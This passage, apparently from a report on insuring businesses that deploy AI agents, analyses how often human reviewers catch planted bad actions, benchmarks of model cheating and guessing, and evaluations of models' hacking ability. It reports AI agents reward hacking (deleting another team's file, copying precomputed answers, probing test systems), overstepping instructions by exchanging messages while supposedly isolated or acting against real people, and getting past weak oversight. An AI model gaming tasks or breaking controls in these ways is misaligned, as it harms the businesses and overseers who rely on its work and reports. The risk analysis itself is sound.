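The most detailed usage data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Until August 2026, it asked the user by default before doing either. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, so they are willing to say no. Plans are probably easier to judge than commands.

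Many users turn off approval requests altogether. Anthropic found that 62% of users had used a mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode. About half of active command-line users had written a rule to allow certain commands, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. A business could therefore truthfully tell its insurer that its coding agent asks for approval, even though its staff have turned the requests off.

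People give an AI agent more freedom as they gain experience with it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work the agent does on its own) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That may suit programming, where a developer can often undo a bad edit, but interrupting an agent can't reverse a refund it has already issued. Many interruptions have little to do with safety. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

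Evidence from other companies is more limited. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. At Microsoft, Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises the developers' practice as spot-checking and heuristic judgment rather than full review.

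Failed reviews also appear in damage reports. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the approval request didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows anything the script contains. Because these reports are a collection of failures, they can't show how often review prevented damage.

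### How many errors reviewers catch

To find out how many bad actions people approve, researchers plant some. Four experiments from 2026 did this with AI agents:

- Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.
- Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people with basic Python skills or better check a coding agent's work. Some of the code contained silent defects, which the automatic checks didn't reveal.
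- Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's actions in email, shared documents and purchasing.
- Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Some of its actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages.

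| Experiment | Planted errors per person | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 command in a whole session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 2 silent defects in 6 tasks | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 of 12 actions | 45% with an ordinary request, 76% with the best display |
| Yan | 7 of 18 actions | 60% when people decided on every action |

People caught the smallest share of errors in the experiments where errors were rarest. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that rarity was the cause. But bad actions are also rare in most real workplaces, so an insurer should hesitate to rely on a catch rate from a test in which half the actions were bad.

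Anthropic's figure may be too low for other reasons. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose, and the company was making the case for its own automated check, auto mode. Auto mode uses a second model to block risky commands, and it stopped 89% of the planted ones. The software developer Willison accepts that this is better than constant requests for approval but points out that 11% still got through. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review for high-stakes systems.

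In the experiment, human review added little to the automated check. Auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers had caught only 6 of them. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16. Using both would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

#### Volume, time and experience

Anthropic's testers got worse at reviewing commands as a session went on, catching about 17% of dangerous ones early but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

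People also tend to catch more when they take longer. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Participants probably spent some of the extra time fixing the defect, so giving reviewers five more minutes might not help as much as the difference suggests. The evidence on time pressure comes mainly from interviews. One regular AI user told the same researchers, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless." *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners also vary their oversight with time pressure, risk and trust.

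Reviewers can't reliably tell when they have failed. When participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Beginner programmers caught 17% of the defects and advanced programmers caught 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

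A recent failure may make people more alert, but not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they give reason to doubt that one training session or one bad incident will keep reviewers careful for a year.

Doctors have similar trouble with wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and about 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made up the suggestions,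 so the experiment measures trust in a machine's advice, not the performance of a real product.

Training in AI may not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared trained doctors who received some wrong advice with others who received error-free advice. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those with some wrong advice scored 14 percentage points lower.

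#### Explanations and displays

Explanations sometimes help people check an AI's answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without AI. Those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses did no better than the unaided group. When the top diagnosis on the list was wrong, they followed it in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with about 25% to 31% for wrong diagnoses in the other two formats.

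Part of the benefit came from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step than when it gave a single diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where every format was equally right or wrong, they found no significant benefit from the reasoning. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

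A clearer record of an agent's work can also give reviewers false confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Their 12 participants found errors faster with it, but were no more accurate overall and felt more confident when they missed an error. In an earlier test, a participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two.

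Hossain and colleagues had more success by showing reviewers evidence that didn't come from the agent. In one scenario, an agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor. The request looks harmless, but the agent built the file from raw invoice records even though the user had said to send only totals. The table gives results for four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
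|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's instructions and a full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Organising them brought a further gain, but that could be due to chance. This suggests that the retailer should show staff the order, the receipt and any earlier refunds along with the amount. The reviews would take longer, and staff would refuse a few more honest customers.

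### Reviewing fewer actions

If reviewers get worse as they review more actions, a business could show them fewer. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes software that sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it, then blocks the dangerous ones, allows the low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person.

An invented example shows how good the sorting has to be. A company's agent requests 2,000 approvals a day, 10 of them harmful. One reviewer looks at all 2,000 and catches 30% of the harmful ones, stopping 3. In the alternative design, software selects the 100 riskiest actions and the reviewer catches 80% of the harmful ones among them. If the software selects a share s of the harmful actions, the number stopped is:

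10 × s × 0.8 = 8s

This is more than 3 only if s is above 3/8, so the software must select more than 37.5% of the harmful actions.

| Share of harmful actions selected | Stopped per day | Let through per day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (100 actions chosen at random) | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| 37.5% | 3 | 7 |
| 60% | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| 90% | 7.2 | 2.8 |

Existing software might be able to do this. The quick first stage of auto mode flagged 93.4% of the 52 real unauthorised actions and 8.5% of harmless ones. At those rates, it would flag about 178 of the company's 2,000 actions. If the reviewer checked 100 of the 178 at random, they would see about 52% of the harmful actions and stop about 4.2 a day. But Anthropic built the filter for coding, and a filter for refunds might do worse.

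The 80% catch rate is harder to justify. The reviewer would have almost five minutes per action in an eight-hour day instead of 14 seconds, but reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' test reached only 76% even with the best display, and half the actions in that test were harmful. Yan's results also suggest that people don't necessarily review more carefully when they get fewer requests. Participants in one group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, and chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules. They received an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40% for people who decided on every action. The comparison is imperfect because Yan recruited some extra participants only for the rules group, and the rules that participants in that group set determined which actions they saw.

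The break-even share is the catch rate under full review divided by the catch rate under selective review. If full review catches 30% and selective review catches 50%, the software must select more than 60% of the harmful actions for selective review to catch more. If fatigue lowers the full-review rate to 5%, as it did late in Anthropic's long sessions, and selective review catches 80%, the break-even share is 6.25%, which is hardly better than choosing at random.

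An insurer cares about the money lost as well as the number of bad actions. But a business that selects only the largest refunds for review would miss a run of fraudulent $80 ones, so it should also check a random sample of the actions it didn't select. If the software selects 37.5% of the harmful actions, 6.25 a day remain among the 1,900 actions not selected, and a random sample of 20 of those a day would include a harmful one about every 15 days. That is slow, but without a sample the business may not find out what its software misses until customers complain.

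How much review an agent needs also depends on the AI system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. An insurer can't work out the right amount of review from a system's accuracy score.

### What to ask about the reviewers

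Underwriters may be too easily satisfied with how policyholders oversee AI. Trout and colleagues cite one survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one in five businesses reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends judging oversight by what people detect, how well they intervene, how long they take, how hard they have to concentrate and whether the business recovers, rather than by whether there is an approval button.

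The override rate, the share of requests that reviewers reject, is easy to collect but doesn't show on its own how well they catch bad requests. The retailer's staff reject 4% of refunds above $100. If 0.5% of those refunds are bad, a perfect reviewer would reject only that 0.5%. A reviewer who rejected 4% at random would have the same override rate as the staff but stop only 4% of the bad refunds. The insurer should ask how many of the rejected refunds were bad and how many of the approved ones later proved to be bad.

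Time per decision can reveal approvals given without review. If it takes 40 seconds to open the order and the receipt, a clerk who approves in 5 seconds hasn't read them. In Yan's study, participants who decided on every action spent about 8 seconds on each. But slow decisions aren't always good. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers took longer and approved more harmful actions when they saw the full history than when they saw an organised version of the same facts.

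To assess workload, the insurer needs the number of decisions per reviewer per hour, the longest stretch without a break, and whether the reviewer has other work at the same time. It should also ask what share of actions skipped review because someone had clicked "don't ask again".

Planted errors are the best test, because they measure the catch rate directly. The retailer could put false refund requests into the normal queue without warning, at different times of day, and set the payment system to block them even if a clerk approves them. Two a week would give 104 results a year. If staff caught 80%, the true rate would probably lie between about 71% and 87%. With 20 results, the range would be about 58% to 92%. A clerk who rejects everything would catch every planted error, so the retailer should also count the legitimate requests that staff refuse.

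Planted errors also let the insurer observe part of a reviewer's care that it otherwise couldn't see. If a retailer's premium depended on how many planted errors its reviewers caught, the retailer would have a reason to plant obvious ones, so the insurer or an outside tester should write them.

### The case for weak review

Even poor reviewers can stop an attack that requires repeated bad requests. If each catch is independent of the others, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of bad requests has about a 95% chance of catching at least one of 20. At a 5% catch rate, the chance falls to about 64%. The first catch ends the attack if it leads somebody to stop the agent. For a single disastrous action, such as deleting a database, the reviewer has only one chance to catch it.

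Review also slows an agent down. At 14 seconds a decision, one person can release only about 250 actions an hour. A rate limit could slow the agent just as much at much lower cost, and would work equally well throughout the day.

Xu and colleagues observe that businesses also keep human sign-off so that someone remains accountable for an agent's costly mistakes. They consider this reasonable for high-risk actions but say that requiring sign-off by default weakens the economic case for automation. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) distinguishes oversight, which can stop an action, from governance, which makes an organisation answer for it. A record of who approved a refund, and what they saw, would help a claims adjuster and might encourage managers to staff the review properly.

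An approver's signature doesn't reduce the loss by itself. If the company allows a clerk 14 seconds per decision, the clerk takes the blame for what is largely the company's staffing decision. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that the usual summaries of an agent's steps create "an illusion of accountability" because they don't help people verify the work. An insurer can require a named approver for the claims record, but it should base any discount on how many planted errors that person catches.

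## Tests that keep the controls and change the model

A business depends less on its reviewers when its agent makes fewer bad requests. To measure how much the model affects this, a tester can give several models the same tasks and compare how often each does harm. In tests from late 2026, the worst model's rate was at least 15 times the best one's, which gives an insurer reason to consider the model when setting a premium.

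### Cheating on the same tasks

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It includes a test of reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task through a shortcut that defeats its purpose. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

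Gray Swan tested 20 models on 25 scenarios. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged across the scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models, which anyone can download | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
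| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon, so two retailers that rent from the same provider can pose quite different risks. Because three providers hold most of the market, the provider's name does little to separate applicants. Insurers can separate them better by the version each business uses.

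Every model faced the same scenarios across 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. Gray Swan also keeps its tasks private so that developers can't train models on them. But a cheating rate doesn't show which tools a model had or how much it reasoned before acting, and differences in those settings could account for part of the gap between two models. They are unlikely to explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%, but could more easily explain the one between 4.1% and 8.0%. So could chance, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

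Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a much smaller spread between models when it looked for cheating in its own tests of hacking skill. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives cheating rates for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cheating. The spread depends heavily on which models a tester includes, so an insurer whose customers all rent leading models would see smaller differences than Gray Swan's full table suggests.

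### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

An agent can also do harm by answering a question when it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures this with factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. The testing firm calls the result a hallucination rate, and calculates it like this:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

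Gemini 4 Argon guessed 4% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 11%. In posts from October and November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The settings differed, with the Gemini models running at high reasoning effort and the other two at maximum. GPT-6.2 Astra has the best score in Gray Swan's cheating test but guessed the most often of these four models.

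A 50% guessing rate doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are wrong, because the calculation leaves out every question the model got right. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48. If a is the share it gets right and w the share it gets wrong, then:

a − w = 0.48 and w = 0.5 × (1 − a)

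These give a = 65% and w = 17%. The same calculation for Gemini 4 Carbon, with a net score of 54 and a guessing rate of 11%, gives a = 59% and w = 5%.

| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 |

An insurer that covers bad advice would prefer Gemini 4 Carbon, but the retailer might not, because its staff would have to answer more of the questions. A low guessing rate can also be a sign of a weak model. In an earlier edition of the test, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, though it is so small that it could hardly have answered most of the questions correctly.

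The benchmark tests recall of facts from training, whereas the refund agent can look up the order and the returns policy. The retailer can reduce guessing by giving the agent good documents, so the gap between models may be smaller on the retailer's questions than on the benchmark. But the retailer has no enforced control that makes a model answer "I don't know" instead of guessing.

### Keeping the model and changing the software

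Other researchers keep the model the same and vary its scaffold, the software that organises its work. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared four arrangements across six models and four safety benchmarks. In the simplest, the model answers directly, and in ReAct it alternates between reasoning and using tools. The multi-agent scaffold divides the work among several copies of the model, and map-reduce splits the input into pieces, processes each separately and combines the results.

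The pooled share of safe responses was 75.9% with direct answers, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with a multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce. With the same models, unsafe responses rose from 24.1% with direct answers to 31.4% with map-reduce, a relative increase of about 30%. But map-reduce improved results on a benchmark of whether models refuse harmless requests, and the multi-agent scaffold slightly reduced sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Each benchmark defines "safe" differently, so the pooled figure is only a rough measure.

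These scaffolds were designed to organise work, not to prevent losses. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) varied both the model and the restrictions around it. Thaman gave 13 models the same basic software, which let them run commands and read and write files. Their cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman then hardened the environment, mainly by removing opportunities to cheat. The average cheating rate fell by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, with no loss of successful work.

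One task was to search a large log for certain records. OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers in a nearby folder and copied them. When Thaman removed the folder, o3 searched the log as intended. Narrowing the refund agent's permissions works the same way, by keeping it from opening orders it might misuse.

Thaman's results also show why nobody can give a single figure for the model's share of the risk. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and initial training but differ in their later training. V3 cheated at a rate of 0.6%, and R1-Zero at 13.9%. If hardening reduced both rates by the average 87.7%, they would fall to about 0.07% and 1.7%, and the gap between the models would shrink from 13.3 percentage points to about 1.6.

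| Model | Ordinary environment | Hardened environment (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 0.1% |

Replacing R1-Zero with V3 would remove 13.3 percentage points of cheating in the ordinary environment but only 1.6 in the hardened one. Hardening would remove 12.2 points for R1-Zero and 0.5 for V3. Each change reduces cheating less once the business has made the other, so an insurer that added a discount for a good model to a discount for good controls would count some of the same avoided losses twice. An insurer should ask how much the choice of model changes the risk with the applicant's controls switched on.

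The effect of instructions also depends on the model. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking puzzles under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden behaviour and stated that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% on average, but it rose for four models. Some cheating also moved from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's own systems. An insurer that gave every applicant the same discount for a firmly worded prompt would reward some whose agents behaved worse because of it.

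### Which matters more

For harm that software can recognise and block, enforced controls matter more than the model. The retailer's $5,000 daily cap limits a three-day attack to $15,000 with either model in the earlier example. Credentials limited to one team's files would have protected the 9,100 MB file from any of Gray Swan's 20 models.

The model matters more for false statements and for ordinary mistakes below the limits, which those controls don't catch.

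The model and the controls both matter in an attack that takes many attempts. In Gray Swan's public hacking contest of November 2026, attackers succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4% against the least resistant, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts are independent, an attacker with 50 tries would have about a 14% chance of beating Terra at least once and would almost certainly beat Nemotron. A limit of five tries would reduce those chances to about 1.5% and 45%.

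The insurer and the retailer may rank the controls and the model differently, because the controls limit the large payment losses that reach the insurer, while the retailer pays for small errors within the deductible that a better model would prevent. When bad advice leads to an injury, both parties depend largely on the model.

### Why a test score is not a loss rate

Gray Swan's scenarios exist to find out whether a model will take a shortcut, so they offer one far more often than ordinary work does. They also count every instance of cheating equally, whether it would have cost a business $8 or $8 million. To turn a cheating rate into a yearly loss, an insurer needs three more figures:

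yearly loss = opportunities × cheating rate × share the controls miss × average cost

Suppose that one in 1,000 of the retailer's 365,000 yearly conversations gives the agent a chance to take a shortcut, such as paying an undeserved $80 refund to close a complaint. The controls miss these refunds because they fall below the $100 threshold. At a cheating rate of 0.8%, the retailer would make about three bad refunds a year, costing about $230. At 62.8%, it would make about 229, costing about $18,300. Both amounts are small compared with the $146,000 the retailer already loses to honest mistakes.

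If one conversation in ten offered a shortcut, the agent with the higher rate would give away about $5,000 a day, enough to reach the daily cap by itself. The ratio between the two models is the same in both cases, but the premium should be very different. A benchmark can't measure the number of opportunities, because that depends on the retailer's customers and on what the retailer asks the agent to do.

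The ratio may not carry over to other tasks either. Google's newest models were among the most resistant on Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had done better on the cheating tests. Thaman found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Ling and colleagues' simulated investment managers obeyed a limit until they could no longer meet their targets within it. An insurer should use a score from a job similar to the applicant's in type and difficulty.

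Average scores also don't show how consistent an agent is. Trout and colleagues separate capability from reliability (consistency, robustness and predictability) and report that capability is improving faster. Two refund agents might each make mistakes in 0.5% of conversations, one at random and the other by always overpaying when a customer mentions two orders in the same message. Their ordinary losses would be the same, but a customer who discovered the second agent's weakness could exploit it repeatedly. Testers can detect the difference by repeating each conversation several times.

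### A new model under old settings

A provider can change a model without changing its name. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The first version finished in 3 of 10 attempts and, according to AISI, completed 22 steps on average. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a version saved later in the model's development finished in 6 of 10. That version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had managed.

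With only ten attempts, the newer version would do this much better on the first simulation about 18% of the time by chance, even if the two versions were equally capable. The success on the second simulation makes a real improvement more likely. The tests measured hacking, not customer service, but a business that recorded only the model's name would have had no record of the change in version.

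A model update could change the retailer's average loss even if every setting stayed the same. If the agent's error rate doubled from 0.5% to 1% halfway through the policy, the year's refund errors would cost $219,000 instead of $146,000. The daily cap would still hold, and the retailer could truthfully report that its configuration had not changed. Every other policyholder using that model would have the same problem on the same day.

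An update can also reduce losses. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs, and its successor, Opus 5.5, cheated in 4.1%. A policy that forbade updates would keep the retailer on the model that cheated more. The ban would also be hard to enforce for long, since providers eventually withdraw old versions.

The insurer could instead require the retailer to record the exact model version, stay on it where the provider allows, and test a new one on past conversations before switching. Detecting a rise from 0.5% to 1% with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 4,700 conversations on each version. The retailer handles that many in five days. A smaller business with 50 conversations a day would need about three months of records, and by then the provider might have released another model. An insurer could pool test conversations from many such businesses, or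 run the tests itself.

### When a model can break the control

An enforced control holds "whatever the model outputs" only if the model can't find a way around it. Recent tests of hacking ability show how quickly models can become capable of this. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step test. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average, according to AISI.

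The conditions favoured the models. AISI notes that its simulated networks lack active defenders, defensive software and penalties for setting off alarms. The test also asked the models to attack, so it measured their ability to attack rather than their tendency to. It shows that one generation of models may be able to carry out an attack that the previous generation couldn't, but not that the attack would succeed against a well-defended network.

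Other tests show a similar rise. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra the same challenges on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the hardest category.

An insurer can include this in the value of a control. Let h be the chance that the control holds during an attack, C the loss if it holds and U the loss if it fails:

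expected loss in an attack = h × C + (1 − h) × U

For the retailer's three-day attack, C is $15,000 and U is $240,000. If the cap is certain to hold, it saves $225,000. If the chance of failure is 1%, the expected loss is $17,250, so the cap saves $222,750. If the chance of failure is 20%, the expected loss is $60,000 and the saving is $180,000. The cap is worth having in all three cases, but if it can fail, the retailer's maximum loss is $240,000, not $15,000.

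A refund agent with access to one narrow payment function has few ways to attack the cap and usually no reason to try. But agents have gone beyond their instructions while doing other work. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Faisal. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes a test in which AISI's agents used their internet access to act against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. According to The Decoder, AISI warned that harm could grow even if cheating rates stay constant, because more capable models may find more damaging methods that are harder to detect.

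A criminal can also use a capable model to attack the retailer's payment system from outside, and choosing a well-behaved model for the refund agent doesn't protect against this. Attackers may prefer open-weight models because they can remove the safeguards. In 2025 those models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in AISI's hacking tests. AISI later found that the gap had narrowed, although it doesn't assume that open-weight models will match the most recent advances.

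More capable models weaken some controls more than others. Nobody defends AISI's simulated networks, so its results provide little evidence about a business whose staff watch the logs and can disconnect a system within minutes. As models improve, an insurer should give less credit for a barrier that nobody monitors, and ask when someone last tried to break it and with which model.

### Rating models as insurers rate cars

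Car insurers charge different premiums for different models of car without predicting how any one car will behave. Insurers could price AI the same way, using published scores and leaving researchers to study the models' dispositions. Trout and colleagues support part of this idea, recommending test scores as a pricing input that can stand in for the claims history insurers don't yet have.

Public ratings already exist. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Gray Swan intends its tracker to help businesses judge the risk of deploying a particular model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to bypass their safeguards. The safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be bypassed for under $300,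 while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. A dollar figure is useful to an insurer, but FAR.AI tested requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, which have little to do with refunds.

Rating by model has an advantage over inspecting the model because a score only has to predict losses. The insurer doesn't need to know why one model cheats more than another. Rating by model would also give the retailer a reason to choose a safer one. That choice is a form of care the insurer can see on a bill, and the retailer can change models more cheaply than a driver can change cars.

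Past claims are a less reliable guide for AI models than for cars. A car changes little after it leaves the factory, so last year's claims help predict next year's. Actuaries combine a group's own claims with an outside estimate by giving the claims a weight of n / (n + k), where n is the amount of experience and k is the amount at which both get equal weight. Suppose k is 100 policy-years and an insurer has 400 customers on one model. After three months it has 100 policy-years of claims and can give them half the weight. If the provider then replaces the model, much of that experience loses its value and the insurer has to rely on test scores again.

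Published test scores can also be revised, and they depend on the test used. Fortune (2026) found that on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the company changed the model's published hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2%, and the previous model's from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said the new figures were its best estimate of the performance customers would get. Artificial Analysis, using a different test, put the rate for the later GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%. A policy that referred only to a model's "hallucination rate" could lead to a dispute over which figure applied.

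Independent testers avoid some of these problems. Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports doubts about the science of these tests and the independence of the companies that run them. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself under a conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it, and that researchers have repeatedly found AI tests easy to game.

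If premiums depended on a test score, providers would have a stronger reason to train for the test. Comparing scores on public and private questions helps to reveal such training. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found that the two scores differed by only 0.2 points on average, so there was little sign of models having memorised the public set. That could change once premiums depend on the score, and a provider can still train for a test's general style without seeing its questions.

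An insurer could reasonably use model ratings now to adjust premiums modestly, with a separate score for each kind of harm and a new rating whenever the version changes. A difference like that between 4.1% and 8.0% is too uncertain to justify doubling a premium, but one like that between 0.8% and 62.8% is large enough to justify asking a retailer why it chose the second model and requiring tests on the retailer's own complaints before offering cover.

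## Claims data from cyber insurance

AI insurers have very few claims to check their ratings against, while car insurers have decades of them. The closest substitute is data from cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking, data breaches and ransomware (attacks in which criminals lock a company's files and demand money). Cyber insurers have asked customers about their security controls for years, and some have compared the answers with later claims.

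### From questionnaires to scans

Woods and Wolff (2024) divide the history of cyber insurance into three phases: experimentation, data breaches and ransomware. During the data breach phase, insurers learned little about which security controls worked. Seymour and Woods (2024) explained why to American insurance regulators in *Effectiveness of Security Controls*. Breaches were rare outside very large companies, whose networks differed too much to compare. Insurers relied on questionnaires, but applicants' answers were unreliable and asking more questions hurt sales.

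Ransomware gangs then attacked businesses of every kind, which gave insurers many more claims to study. Insurers also began using outside scans, which examine the parts of an applicant's network that anyone can reach from the internet. Some now keep scanning after they sell the policy and warn customers about new weaknesses. Seymour's employer, Coalition, is one of these insurers, so it has a commercial interest in this method.

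### The Marsh McLennan studies

The insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared cybersecurity controls with claims in its 2023 report *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*. It matched clients' answers to a long self-assessment with American claims from November 2020 to November 2021. The clients were in the United States and Canada, according to Computer Weekly's *Prioritise automated hardening over traditional cyber controls, says report*. About 9.6% of companies had an incident in that period. An incident could be a paid claim or just a notice to the insurer about an event that caused no insured loss.

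The self-assessment covers twelve controls that cyber insurers commonly require:

- hardening, which means giving computers and software secure settings
- multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password
- endpoint detection, software that watches laptops and other computers for signs of attack
- limits on administrator rights
- patching, which means installing fixes for known flaws
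- logging and monitoring
- email filtering
- staff training
- replacing or protecting outdated systems
- tested backups
- incident response planning
- checks on suppliers

The analysts tested only the first nine because they wanted controls that make incidents less frequent, not less costly. The study therefore can't show how well backups limit a loss, and it offers no direct evidence about spending caps, which also limit losses.

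For each question, the analysts calculated a "signal strength". This is the share of companies without the control that had an incident, divided by the share of companies with it that did. If the shares were 10% and 5%, the signal strength would be 2.

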